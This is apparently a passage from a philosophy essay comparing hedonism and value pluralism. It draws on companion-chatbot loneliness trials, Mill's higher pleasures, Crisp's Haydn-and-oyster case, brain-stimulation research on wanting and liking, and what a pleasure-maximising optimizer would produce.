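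If there were no letter and no nurse, and Ruth could lie just this once without any effect on her habits, a hedonist would have no reason left to tell Tom the truth. A pluralist would still have one, because the lie would leave Tom wrong about something important to him. But pluralists also value Tom's peace of mind, and some will decide that it matters more and side with the hedonist.

Hedonists and pluralists also largely agree about medical news. If a doctor finds that Tom has an incurable cancer, a hedonist can favor telling him because he can then refuse treatment that would ruin his last months and see the people he wants to see. Telling him also helps other patients believe their doctors when the news is good. A pluralist can accept these reasons and add that Tom's knowledge and freedom matter in themselves. If Tom has asked not to be told, the hedonist will usually respect that, because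 Tom is the best judge of what he can bear, while the pluralist has to weigh his freedom against the value of his knowing.

Hedonism and value pluralism may agree even in cases that seem designed to divide them. Suppose a woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is, and grieves again each time someone tells her he is dead. A hedonist would stop telling her. Many pluralists would too, since knowledge that lasts ten minutes has little value. The theories disagree about a deception only if it stays hidden, harms nobody, and deprives someone of a truth they could have kept, and few everyday lies can be relied on to meet all three conditions.

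### Company without a friend

AI companions are programs that talk as a friend would, offering attention, sympathy and jokes at any hour, but most people would deny that they are real friends. If one gave Ruth everything she feels on a Thursday, a hedonist would not object to her replacing Tom with it. Several trials since 2025 have randomly assigned people to different kinds of contact with chatbots, and the results so far give a hedonist little reason to recommend such contact.

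The most direct comparison is a preregistered trial by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li, described in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*. For two weeks, 296 students in their first term at university either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9 percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

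Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the study had 183 participants and that Replika had no overall effect on their loneliness or their relationships with other people. The word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

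*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial that measured pleasure and attachment separately. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions also improved people's mood slightly more, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit faded too. After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

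Meanwhile, people grew more attached to the warm versions, which raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points and the wish for future AI companionship by about the same amount. Across all versions, 45 percent of people came to both like and want their AI more, while 23 percent came to want it more but like it less. Kirk and colleagues treat the second pattern as a sign of dependence, and estimate that it occurs in one additional person for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. For a hedonist, the extra wanting has no value because it adds no pleasure.

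In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. At the end, those who had spent more time on it were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

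Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, compared using AI with going without it by assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely (an estimated effect of −0.10) and met more people in person, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to AI. Most of them (84 percent) said they used AI mainly for productivity, and without it some asked other people for help. Asking a neighbour about a tax form is a nuisance, but it seems to be slightly fecund, in Bentham's sense of leading to further pleasures.

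For now, both advisers would tell Ruth to keep Tom. They might also agree about a housebound man who has nobody to talk to, since a pluralist wouldn't object to a small improvement in his mood. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks chatbots fail to create connection because people don't feel known by another person. If he is right, part of what Ruth would miss is a feeling. A hedonist would be content with a machine that could reliably produce that feeling, but a pluralist wants somebody to know her.

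These trials lasted a few weeks and mostly involved a few minutes of conversation a day. Kirk and colleagues also used a model far smaller than the leading systems of its time. A later companion might stay charming for years, relieve loneliness better than a stranger does, and leave people wanting human company as much as before. The hedonist's case for Tom would then rest only on whatever he still did better than the companion, while the pluralist would still believe that a friend is worth having for his own sake.

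In ordinary life, therefore, the two theories overlap in what they recommend. The hedonist recommends friendship, honesty and poetry because of how they currently affect people's feelings. Lies tend to come out, simple games become boring, and chatbots lose their appeal within a month. These facts depend on what people are like and what they have made so far, and companies that sell companionship have a strong incentive to make chatbots that stay appealing for longer.

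## Are Mill's higher pleasures still a form of hedonism?

Smart preferred poetry to pushpin because people don't get bored with it and it helps them to make others happy. Mill accepted arguments of this kind, but in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* he says hedonists can also take "higher ground". He thinks some pleasures are better than others in quality, so a hedonist can prefer a little of one to a lot of another. If he is right, hedonists have a reason to favour poetry and friendship that could still hold even after someone invented a pleasure that was easier to produce, but it is not obvious that they would still be hedonists.

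Critics such as Thomas Carlyle called utilitarianism a "pig philosophy". Mill replied that people can enjoy things that pigs can't, and that the pleasures of thought, feeling, imagination and conscience are worth more than those of the body. Crisp (1997), in *Mill on Utilitarianism*, takes Mill's "quantity" to mean a pleasure's intensity and duration, and his "quality" to mean what the pleasure is like in itself.

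### The competent judges

Mill decides which of two pleasures is better by the preferences of people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel they ought to, that one is better. If they would choose it even knowing that it brought more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that they could enjoy, Mill says it is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. If the judges disagree, he goes with the majority.

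Mill is sure that people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure would prefer the higher. He thinks it "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees has tried only one of the two lives. The argument goes back to Plato. In the *Republic*, Socrates trusts the philosopher to rank the pleasures of profit, honour and knowledge because the philosopher has experienced all three (Crisp and Kringelbach, 2017, *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*). Socrates then calculates that a philosopher king's life is 729 times as pleasant as a tyrant's.

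The judges' preference is evidence that a pleasure is better, but it does not make the pleasure better. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, compares the judges to a jury, which tries to discover what happened and may get it wrong. He adds that a single choice proves little. A judge who is tired of poetry may play pushpin for an evening without thinking it the better pleasure.

It is harder to be sure that anyone can judge both sides fairly. The philosopher Alan Ryan doubted that a half-hearted sensualist could assess a life of debauchery, or that a sensualist flicking through Hume could assess philosophy. Crisp answers that many philosophers he knows appreciate both. They may be able to compare poetry with whisky, but nobody has lived as both a human being and a pig. Crisp thinks people have some idea of a pig's life because they also eat, drink, sleep and play, while a pig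 has no idea of a human life. But people can eat lunch while worrying about the rent, so they may still not know much about how a contented pig feels.

### The collapse dilemma

Suppose all the judges prefer poetry to pushpin. If they prefer it because it is more pleasant, a hedonist should agree, but "quality" adds nothing to what Bentham already said. If they prefer it for some other reason, something besides pleasantness makes one experience better than another, and Mill has given up hedonism. According to Crisp, this is by far the most common objection to Mill's doctrine.

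F. H. Bradley, a Victorian critic of utilitarianism, objected to the utilitarian instruction to produce the greatest amount of pleasure. To follow it when choosing between a little poetry and a lot of pushpin, utilitarians need to express both in the same units. If they can, they have turned quality into quantity, and if they can't, the instruction gives no answer. Fletcher (2008), in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, points out that this differs from the complaint that Mill is secretly a pluralist. Bradley objects to the idea of a greatest amount, which a utilitarian needs whether or not pleasure is the only good.

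Sidgwick kept hedonism and rejected quality. He held that any comparison of quality between pleasures "must really resolve itself into quantitative" comparison.

Sidgwick explained why pleasures that differ only in quantity can seem to differ in quality. Some pleasures bring pain during or after them, and a hedonist can call these inferior by subtracting the pain. Sidgwick also warned against confusing an intense sensation with an intense pleasure, since a subtle feeling can be more pleasant than a strong one.

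A judge might still insist that poetry is less pleasant than pushpin but better. Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that a person finds desirable merely as a feeling, leaving aside its causes and consequences. On that definition, the judge must prefer poetry for something other than the feeling, such as its later effects or her understanding of a good poem.

Moore agreed with Mill that some less pleasant states are better than more pleasant ones, but he took this as a reason to reject hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good. He compared pleasure to colour. If colour were the only good thing, nobody would have a reason to prefer red to blue, unless red were somehow more of a colour. In the same way, a person who thinks only pleasure is good has no reason to prefer one kind of pleasure to another, unless it contains more pleasure.

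### A very long life in warm water

Crisp asks his readers to imagine being a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers the soul either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and good company, and die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like that of someone floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as the soul likes.

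If only intensity and duration matter, the soul should choose the oyster's life, provided it is long enough. Suppose a year as Haydn is worth 1,000 units and a year as the oyster is worth 1. Haydn's 77 years are then worth 77,000 units, and the oyster's life is worth more once it lasts longer than 77,000 years. Crisp stipulates that the oyster's enjoyment never fades, so boredom doesn't reduce the value of its later years.

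Crisp would refuse the oyster's life however long it is, and he thinks many other people would too. But he notes that many non-hedonist theories face the same problem. A pluralist could add a million units for Haydn's symphonies and friendships, and a long enough oyster life would still have a higher total. Haydn's life is better than the oyster's at every length only if the value of the oyster's pleasure can never add up to the value of Haydn's life, and a theory can deny that it adds up this way without accepting any goods besides pleasure.

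### Quality as part of pleasantness

Crisp thinks the critics who pose this dilemma beg the question, because they assume that how pleasant an experience is depends only on its intensity and duration. Mill can say that it also depends on the kind of pleasure. Lasting four minutes is not good in itself, but it affects how much a pleasure is worth, and being mental, noble or profound could do the same. If asked why these features matter, Mill can say that they just do, since Bentham has no deeper explanation of why intensity matters.

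Fletcher reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler example. One person reads Plato and another swings on an office chair, and their pleasures are equal in intensity and duration. Suppose the first pleasure is worth 7 and the second 5. Moore would say the extra 2 must come from a second good, such as the use of the intellect. But if quality is a feature of the pleasure itself, as intensity is, the extra 2 can come from the pleasure.

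The extra value could also come from what the philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls an intensifier, which makes a good thing better without being good itself. If using the intellect works like this, it makes Ruth's enjoyment of Plato more valuable but has no value when she is bored.

These replies show that Mill's doctrine is consistent, but not that it is true or even very different from pluralism. Crisp asks why nobility, if it can make an enjoyable experience better, could not also add value to an experience that nobody enjoys. Mill rules this out without explaining why. Fletcher shows that Mill could borrow Moore's idea of an organic unity, a whole worth more than the sum of its parts. Pleasure might be worth 5 and the use of a higher faculty 0, but the two together 10. Yet Moore used the same kind of calculation to argue against hedonism. A hedonist who adopts Moore's idea will agree with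 many pluralists about every case, including that joyless study is worthless, and disagree mainly about what to call the theory.

Counting quality does not by itself guarantee that Haydn's life is better than the oyster's either. If quality makes Haydn's pleasures count for a thousand times as much, the oyster only needs to live a thousand times as long, or 77 million years. Saunders thinks people can trade quality against quantity, as they do with wine, and that "higher" is a comparative term like "taller". For example, chess is higher than draughts, which is higher than pushpin. He believes this reading can answer Crisp's case, but it cannot if people trade quality against quantity at a constant rate.

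Each century of the oyster's life could add less value than the one before. If the first century were worth 1 unit and each later century half as much as the previous one, the oyster's life would never be worth more than 2 units. A hedonist would then have to explain why the second century is worth half as much as the first when it is just as pleasant.

### Riley's infinite superiority

The philosopher Jonathan Riley takes Mill's phrase "any quantity" literally. He reads Mill as saying that a higher pleasure is infinitely more pleasant than a lower one, so no amount of the lower can equal even a little of the higher. Riley thus largely accepts the first half of the dilemma, since quality becomes a difference in how pleasant things are. But his reading still adds something to Bentham, because no increase in intensity or duration can make a lower pleasure equal to a higher one. It also answers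 Bradley's question about units, because a person compares the higher pleasures first and looks at the lower ones only to break a tie.

Sidgwick thought hedonists did not absolutely have to rule out that the smallest amount of one kind of pleasure might outweigh the greatest amount of another. If Haydn's pleasures outweigh the oyster's in this way, his life is better however long the oyster lives. Crisp suggests that conducting a single symphony would be enough to make it better.

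The drawback of treating higher pleasures as infinitely superior is that lower pleasures hardly ever affect a decision. Crisp compares reading all of Jane Austen with reading everything except *Northanger Abbey* and also having an enormous variety of bodily pleasures. If reading Austen is infinitely superior, a sensible person gives up the bodily pleasures to read one more novel. Crisp would not blame anyone for skipping the novel. He also finds it puzzling that a tiny step somewhere on a gradual scale from bodily to intellectual pleasures should make an infinite difference. Riley avoids a gradual scale by dividing pleasures into separate classes, but Saunders sees no such division in Mill.

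Mill's test does not support a claim about infinity either. His judges say they would not exchange poetry for as much pushpin as they are capable of enjoying. A human being can enjoy perhaps eighty years of pushpin, so their testimony is no evidence about ten million years of basking.

### Feldman's adjusted pleasures

Fred Feldman defended Mill's consistency in 1996. Fletcher cites his defence as a detailed version of the idea that value belongs to whole states of affairs, such as Ruth's taking an hour's pleasure in a sonnet. The sonnet is part of that state of affairs, though not of her feeling, so it can affect the state's value. Feldman can therefore say that every good thing is a case of someone being pleased, while denying that the amount of pleasure alone determines how good it is.

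The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes later work in which Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude, that of being pleased about something. One of his theories adjusts the value of a pleasure according to whether what the person is pleased about is true, and another according to whether it deserves pleasure. Suppose Ruth gets 10 units of pleasure from the thought that Tom likes her. A truth-adjusted theory might count all 10 if he does and only 1 if he despises her.

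This escapes the second half of the dilemma if hedonism means only that all good things are pleasures, but not if it also means that pleasantness is the only thing that makes them good. Crisp calls this stronger view "full" hedonism and attributes it to Mill. Ruth feels the same in both cases, so the pleasantness of her Thursdays can't explain the missing 9 units.

If we adjust for quality by multiplying the oyster's pleasure by any fixed number above zero, a long enough oyster life is still better than Haydn's. Multiplying by zero makes Haydn's life better, but it also implies that a contented pig gains nothing from its contentment. Mill never went that far. He hoped for lives as rich as possible in both the quantity and the quality of their enjoyments.

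### Brink and the pleasures of doing things

In English, a pleasure can be a feeling or an activity. Someone who enjoys punting can say it gives her pleasure or it is one of her pleasures. Saunders thinks Mill often meant activities. Mill calls music a pleasure, and says that people desire some things for "the pleasure inherent in themselves". Crisp is inclined to think Mill meant feelings, because he pairs pleasures with pains, and nobody who hates housework calls it "one of my pains". Saunders dismisses this as a possible quirk of English.

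David Brink, whose 1992 article Saunders cites, also reads Mill as valuing the activities. But Brink uses "hedonism" only for theories about mental states, so he does not count Mill as a hedonist. Brink accepts the second half of the dilemma. On this reading, Socrates has the better life because he uses his capacity to reason and choose, and the judges prefer his life because they recognise this.

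This reading fits well with what the judges say and with Mill's remarks about dignity, but less well with his statement that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. The oyster exercises no higher capacities, so Haydn's life is far better to begin with. For Haydn's life to remain better however long the oyster lives, Mill, on Brink's reading, also has to say that no amount of mild pleasure can make up for the lack of such activity.

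Crisp ultimately rejects hedonism, though he doesn't attribute that step to Mill. He imagines a morose naturalist who catalogues the plants and animals of an unexplored part of Africa. The man neither enjoys nor dislikes the work, but Crisp thinks it still makes his life better for him. Mill could not agree, even on Saunders's reading, because an activity that someone doesn't enjoy is hardly one of their pleasures.

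### Is there one kind of pleasantness in the brain?

Twenty years later, Crisp and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach reasoned that if higher and lower pleasures are pleasant in different ways, the brain probably produces the two kinds of pleasantness differently. On what they call the "bolt-on" view, an experience becomes pleasant when the brain activates a pleasure circuit, which is the same for music, drink and sport. On the "dissimilarity" view, there is no common circuit.

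Crisp and Kringelbach think the evidence favours the bolt-on view. They quote a review by Kringelbach and Kent Berridge, which reports that food, sex, drugs, loved ones, music and art produce strikingly similar patterns of brain activity. The overlapping regions include parts of the frontal cortex and deeper structures such as the nucleus accumbens. Crisp and Kringelbach also argue that evolution tends to reuse existing mechanisms, and that a "common currency" of pleasure would make it easier to choose between options such as listening to an opera and looking after one's children.

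They conclude that neuroscience does not currently support Mill's distinction, although better imaging might. They also admit that thought and pleasure together could produce an experience unlike either, and that for now this is mostly a question for introspection. They report from their own introspection that the pleasure of lemonade is pretty much the same as that of music.

The imaging evidence is weaker than it sounds, because each point in a brain scan averages the activity of many neurons. Two pleasures could activate the same region while using different cells within it. The evidence also counts only against the claim that pleasantness itself comes in two kinds. If quality comes from the thinking that accompanies a pleasure, or from the activity a person enjoys, we should expect one shared pleasure circuit, and everyone agrees that reading Plato and drinking lemonade differ elsewhere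 in the brain.

### What an optimizer would make of quality

A strong optimizer that followed Bentham would look for the source of intense, lasting pleasure that used the fewest resources, and it would not need poems. Whether Mill's doctrine would prevent this depends on which reading of it the optimizer follows.

Suppose quality multiplies the value of a pleasure by a fixed number. The optimizer can produce 10 units of simple bliss from one unit of resources. A mind that can enjoy a sonnet takes 1,000 units of resources to run, because it needs a language, memories and some idea of what it is like to be in love. It also gets 10 units of pleasure. If quality multiplies the value of that pleasure by 50, it is worth 500 units, but the same resources would have produced 10,000 units of bliss. The optimizer will choose the sonnet only if quality multiplies its value by more than 1,000.

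On Riley's reading, the extra resources needed to produce higher pleasures don't matter. An optimizer that could produce any higher pleasure would make as much of it as possible, and would provide lower pleasures only where the higher ones required them. People need food, sleep and some lower pleasures to keep doing philosophy, but an optimizer could build minds that never tire. It would also have to rank the higher pleasures. If the pleasures of philosophy belonged to a higher class than those of friendship, it would drop friendship, and might repeat the most efficient moment of philosophical insight indefinitely.

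An optimizer could not rely on Mill's judges to tell it where to stop. They can compare only pleasures they have had, and the optimizer would search among pleasures that no human has felt. It could create new minds to try them, but it could also design those minds to prefer whichever pleasures took the fewest resources to produce.

Even if quality made poetry and friendship worth the resources they require, the optimizer might not produce the real things. Crisp describes Ahmed, who leads a life full of intellectual, moral and bodily pleasures, and Bina, who is in a coma and dreams a life that feels the same as his. The case is a variation on Nozick's experience machine, which gives people any experiences they like. If quality lies wholly within experience, Bina's life is as good as Ahmed's, and the optimizer will produce whichever takes fewer resources.

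Some of the higher pleasures would survive this fairly well. A person who dreams a valid proof and follows every step has understood some mathematics, and a poem read in a dream is still a poem. Friendship would not survive, because Ruth could enjoy Tom's company forever even if Tom did not exist. Even the mathematics is at risk if the optimizer can produce the thrill of understanding without the understanding, as sometimes happens when people wake up delighted with an idea from a dream and then find that it makes no sense.

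Mill could say that Ahmed's pleasures are better because they are genuine. Crisp notes that this reply changes what pleasantness is. Bina cannot detect any difference, so she would no longer be the final authority on how pleasant her own experience is. Feldman's truth adjustment gives the same verdict without this problem, but an optimizer could easily satisfy it by filling the planet with minds that take intense pleasure in the truth that seven is a prime number.

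If the value lies in activities, as Brink reads Mill, the dream is not enough, because somebody has to actually read the poem, and Tom has to exist and be fond of Ruth. But then Mill is a pluralist, at least of the kind who thinks that friendship and knowledge benefit only people who enjoy them. He would also face Sidgwick's question to pluralists about how to weigh an hour of friendship against an hour of poetry.

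## Can pleasure be produced without its usual sources?

An optimizer can do without poems and friends only if it can make minds feel good in some other way. The best-known evidence that this is possible is Olds and Milner's experiment with lever-pressing rats, which began with a surgical mistake.

### The misplaced electrode

*James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) reports that Olds knew little about the brain, and that Milner, a graduate student in Montreal, was teaching him to implant electrodes. They were aiming for a rat's midbrain, but Olds's first electrode ended up much further forward.

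Olds gave a rat a mild electric shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept going back. In his account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he says he first took this for curiosity. But he soon found that he could steer the rat almost anywhere by rewarding each step in the right direction with a shock. He then gave it no food for a day and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. The rat learned to go to a point halfway along one arm, where it got the shock, and always stopped there without reaching the mash.

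Olds and Milner then let rats give themselves the current by pressing a lever, and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). They used fifteen rats, according to SimpleStudy's student revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. The four with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, spent 75 to 92 percent of the time responding when the lever worked but only 6 to 21 percent when it didn't. Rats with electrodes in some other places hardly responded.

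Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that rats pressed a lever up to 7,000 times an hour to send electric current into their own brains. They would cross a grid that gave painful shocks to their feet to reach a lever, and they tolerated more pain for the current than rats that had gone a day without food tolerated for a meal. To test whether pressing was just a compulsion that came from sitting in a small box with a lever, Olds made rats run through a maze to reach it. By the fourth day, they ran almost straight there on their first attempt, before they had received any current that day.

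Norgren says that psychologists at the time treated reinforcement and reward as the same thing and took reward to mean pleasure. They assumed that if a rat would work that hard for the current, the current must feel very good.

### The electrode operator

In Smart and Williams, Smart imagines a human in the rats' place, a bald man with several electrodes sticking out of his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. He asks whether all our moral effort should lead to this, and his first answer is "Surely not".

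Smart then looks for an objection that a hedonist could make. Too much food or drink spoils later pleasures, but an electrode bypasses the body's usual chemistry and might do no such damage. People might enjoy the electrodes so much that they neglected everything else and the human race died out. But suppose the operator does a full day's work, goes home to a few hours at the switch and suffers no after-effects. His pleasure is so great and so easy to repeat that it doesn't need to lead to further pleasures, as Smart thought the pleasure of poetry did. Suppose also that medicine, farming and engineering have advanced so far that most people can spend most of their time like this without hunger or disease. Smart asks whether this would be a satisfactory society and writes, "Surely the pure hedonist would have to say that it was."

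Smart thinks people hesitate to call the operator happy because they don't want to become him, even if they know they would be perfectly contented afterwards. He compares this with a cable car ride he took up a mountain. He bought the ticket knowing he would soon regret it, and halfway up he did, but he would have been annoyed if someone had refused to sell it to him. The electrodes reverse this, since people would object beforehand and be content afterwards. Smart holds that calling a man happy partly expresses approval of his condition, so someone can withhold the word while admitting that the operator enjoys himself. This doesn't help a hedonist, who cares about the enjoyment whether or not anyone approves of it.

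Smart explains enjoyment using a suggestion from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle: people enjoy themselves to the extent that they want to be doing what they are doing and don't want to be doing anything else. A golfer who keeps wishing he were filling in his tax forms is not enjoying his golf. By this standard, a rat that won't leave its lever is enjoying itself very much.

### Wanting without liking

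Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach doubted that pressing a lever was a good measure of pleasure, and used facial expressions instead. Human babies, apes and rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, and gape and shake their heads at bitter ones. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) uses these reactions to separate "liking", the response to something pleasant, from "wanting", the motivation to get it.

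Wanting and pleasure usually occur together, but experiments can separate them. In Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, Kringelbach and Berridge describe rats that lack dopamine, a chemical messenger that many people associate with pleasure. These rats will starve unless someone feeds them, yet they still lick their lips when they taste sugar. Mice with too much dopamine run faster towards sweets than normal mice but lick their lips less. When an electrode raises dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, one of the original "pleasure centres", rats eat more while shaking their heads and wiping their mouths, as if the food had turned bitter.

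So a rat might press a lever thousands of times because each jolt makes it want another, much as Tom might finish a bowl of peanuts long after he has stopped enjoying them. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes a "priming effect", in which a rat works harder for stimulation if it has just had some. This fits Olds's observation that when he turned off the current, a rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. It does not explain why the rats in the maze hurried to the pedal without any recent jolt. They had evidently learned to want the current, but that doesn't show how much they liked it.

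### The patients

In the 1950s Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients, and he gave a few of them buttons to stimulate their own brains. One was a 24-year-old man known as B-19, whom Heath was trying to cure of depression and his attraction to other men. In one three-hour session B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times, or once every seven seconds, and he protested strongly when the session ended.

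Heath reported that the current gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)". Kringelbach and Berridge think it mainly gave him desires. B-19 felt an urge for sex, and another patient felt a strong desire to drink. In their literature reviews, Kringelbach and Berridge found no patient who had described these electrodes as expressly pleasurable.

Heath's report suggests that B-19 felt at least some pleasure. But Heath had a theory to promote, and B-19, a psychiatric patient whose sexuality Heath was trying to change, may not have spoken freely. The 1,500 presses don't show how much pleasure he felt, because mild pleasure with a strong craving could produce as many presses as overwhelming pleasure.

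There is better evidence that a current can cause pleasure, but it comes from only one of Kringelbach and Berridge's patients, an amputee with pain in his missing limb. Stimulating an area in his brain stem relieved the pain and gave him deep feelings of pleasure. At the same time, a scan showed a burst of activity in a small region behind the forehead, which is also active when people enjoy a first sip of chocolate milk. Some of what he felt may have been relief, but hedonists count relief as a pleasure too.

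### Sites that increase liking

Berridge and Kringelbach describe several "hedonic hotspots", small areas of the brain where certain drugs increase liking. Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat. One occupies about a tenth of the nucleus accumbens, and an opioid injected there at least doubles a rat's liking reactions to sugar. The same drug halves these reactions when injected into a "coldspot" further back, but it still makes the rat want to eat.

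Blocking opioids in the hotspot of either the nucleus accumbens or the neighbouring ventral pallidum stops the other hotspot from increasing liking. Kringelbach and Berridge suspect that intense euphoria requires the whole network of hotspots to be active at once. The circuit for wanting is larger and more robust, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

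Opioids seem to contribute to human pleasure too. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave people a drug that blocks opioid receptors. The drug reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures more than their pleasure in symbols of reward such as money. It also reduced brain activity when the reward arrived, but not while they were waiting for it.

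Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, reported another hotspot, in an area that receives signals about smell. Three drugs tested there raised liking reactions to a weak sugar solution to between 173 and 198 percent of their usual level. But the rats showed none of these reactions before they received the sugar, so the drugs seemed to increase an existing pleasure rather than create a new one. This fits the account on the Berridge Lab's website, *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting*, which describes pleasure as a "gloss" that the brain paints onto a sensation.

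If pleasure always has to be attached to a sensation, an optimizer can't produce it without supplying one. But the sensation in this case was the taste of water with 1 percent sugar, which is much easier to supply than supper with a friend. The test might also have missed some pleasure, since a rat with an empty mouth could feel pleasure without licking its lips. Berridge and Kringelbach report that rats come to prefer a place where they have had opioid injections in the accumbens hotspot, which suggests that the injections were rewarding by themselves. However, this preference might be another sign of wanting rather than pleasure.

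### Does the pleasure wear off?

Smart's operator enjoys his electrodes every evening for years. Some of Olds's rats seem to support this. One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then carried on at the same rate. Others kept up a steady rate in daily sessions for months. Rats with electrodes nearer the front of the brain did tire of the stimulation. One pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or all day.

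The evidence from drugs is also mixed. Morphine increases rats' self-stimulation, and *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that rats developed no tolerance to this effect over several weeks of intermittent, increasing doses. But *Decreases in Brain Reward Function Reflect Nicotine- and Methamphetamine-Withdrawal Aversion in Rats* links withdrawal from nicotine and methamphetamine to poorer functioning of the brain's reward system.

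All of this evidence comes from how hard rats work for a current, so it may be evidence only of wanting. Drug users can crave a drug long after it has stopped giving them pleasure, and a rat could likewise keep pressing at a steady rate while its pleasure faded.

More direct evidence about liking is scarce. The brain region that responds to the first sip of chocolate milk stops responding once a person has had enough. People's moods also tend to return to a usual level after good or bad events, called the hedonic set point. The hotspot experiments can't show whether the extra liking would last for years, because repeated injections damage the tissue and weaken the effect, which is why Murata and Berridge tried only one dose of each drug.

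### What this means for Smart's operator

Smart took the rats as evidence that electrodes give great pleasure, but they are weaker evidence than he thought. A real operator with electrodes like the rats' might be unable to stop pressing a switch that he barely enjoys, and a hedonist should want to take it away from him. Ryle's account wrongly implies that this man is enjoying himself, because he wants to press the switch and wants nothing else. An optimizer that measured pleasure by how eagerly its subjects asked for more would make the same mistake, and could fill the world with subjects who crave what they barely enjoy.

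But Smart's argument doesn't depend on those electrodes, because he asks what a hedonist should say about a device that really does give great pleasure. No known principle rules out such a device. An electric current changed how the amputee felt while his circumstances stayed the same. The fragility of the liking circuit is a serious obstacle for a surgeon with one electrode, but an agent that understood the whole network might activate all of it together. An agent able to adjust the hotspots might also be able to adjust the brain mechanisms that satiety and tolerance depend on.

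### A feeling or an attitude

How much such a device would have to do also depends on what pleasure is. On the felt-quality account, pleasure is a way that experience feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) finds this view in John Locke, and describes its central idea as a momentary experience that needs little beyond itself to exist. Cheerful moods support this view, because a person can wake up feeling wonderful without feeling wonderful about anything in particular.

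Its main difficulty is that people disagree about what the feeling is, and some, like Sidgwick, can't find it. A century ago, psychologists trained observers to report on the basic elements of their experience, but different laboratories got different answers. Some observers found that pleasure was a separate sensation, and others that it was a quality of other experiences.

The rival is Feldman's attitudinal account, on which being pleased always means being pleased about something. He holds that this need not involve any feeling, so Ruth can be pleased that her train is on time without feeling any glow. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, argues instead that pleasure is a feeling, though it can contribute to an experience that is about something. It seems odd for a hedonist to say that the only good thing is a state that need not feel like anything. Feldman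 also has to explain Ruth's cheerful mornings, perhaps by saying that she is pleased about how she feels.

If pleasure is an attitude, a surgeon who wants to give Ruth pleasure directly has to give her something to enjoy. This could be a sensation, such as the taste of ice cream, or a memory of last Thursday. It could also be something she falsely believes. If Tom has died, the surgeon could make Ruth believe that he is in the next room, and she would have something to enjoy.

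On the attitudinal account, producing pleasure directly requires a mind that can represent things, which probably takes more resources than producing a bare feeling. But it still doesn't require Tom, so a pluralist can't rely on this account to make an optimizer keep real friendships.

The rats needed a taste before they showed any liking, which is compatible with both the attitudinal and the felt-quality accounts of pleasure. The taste may have been the object of the rats' attitude, or it may merely have triggered a feeling. Berridge's claim that liking on its own needs no object of desire doesn't rule out the attitudinal account, because the claim is about having something to pursue, and a person can enjoy the sun on her face without pursuing anything.

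### Pleasure in artificial minds

An optimizer could probably produce far more pleasure if it didn't have to use brains. Nobody knows whether pleasure is possible without them. Some philosophers think that anything organised in the right way would have feelings, whatever it was made of, while others think that feelings depend on living tissue. The experiments on rats can't show which view is right, because they all used living tissue.

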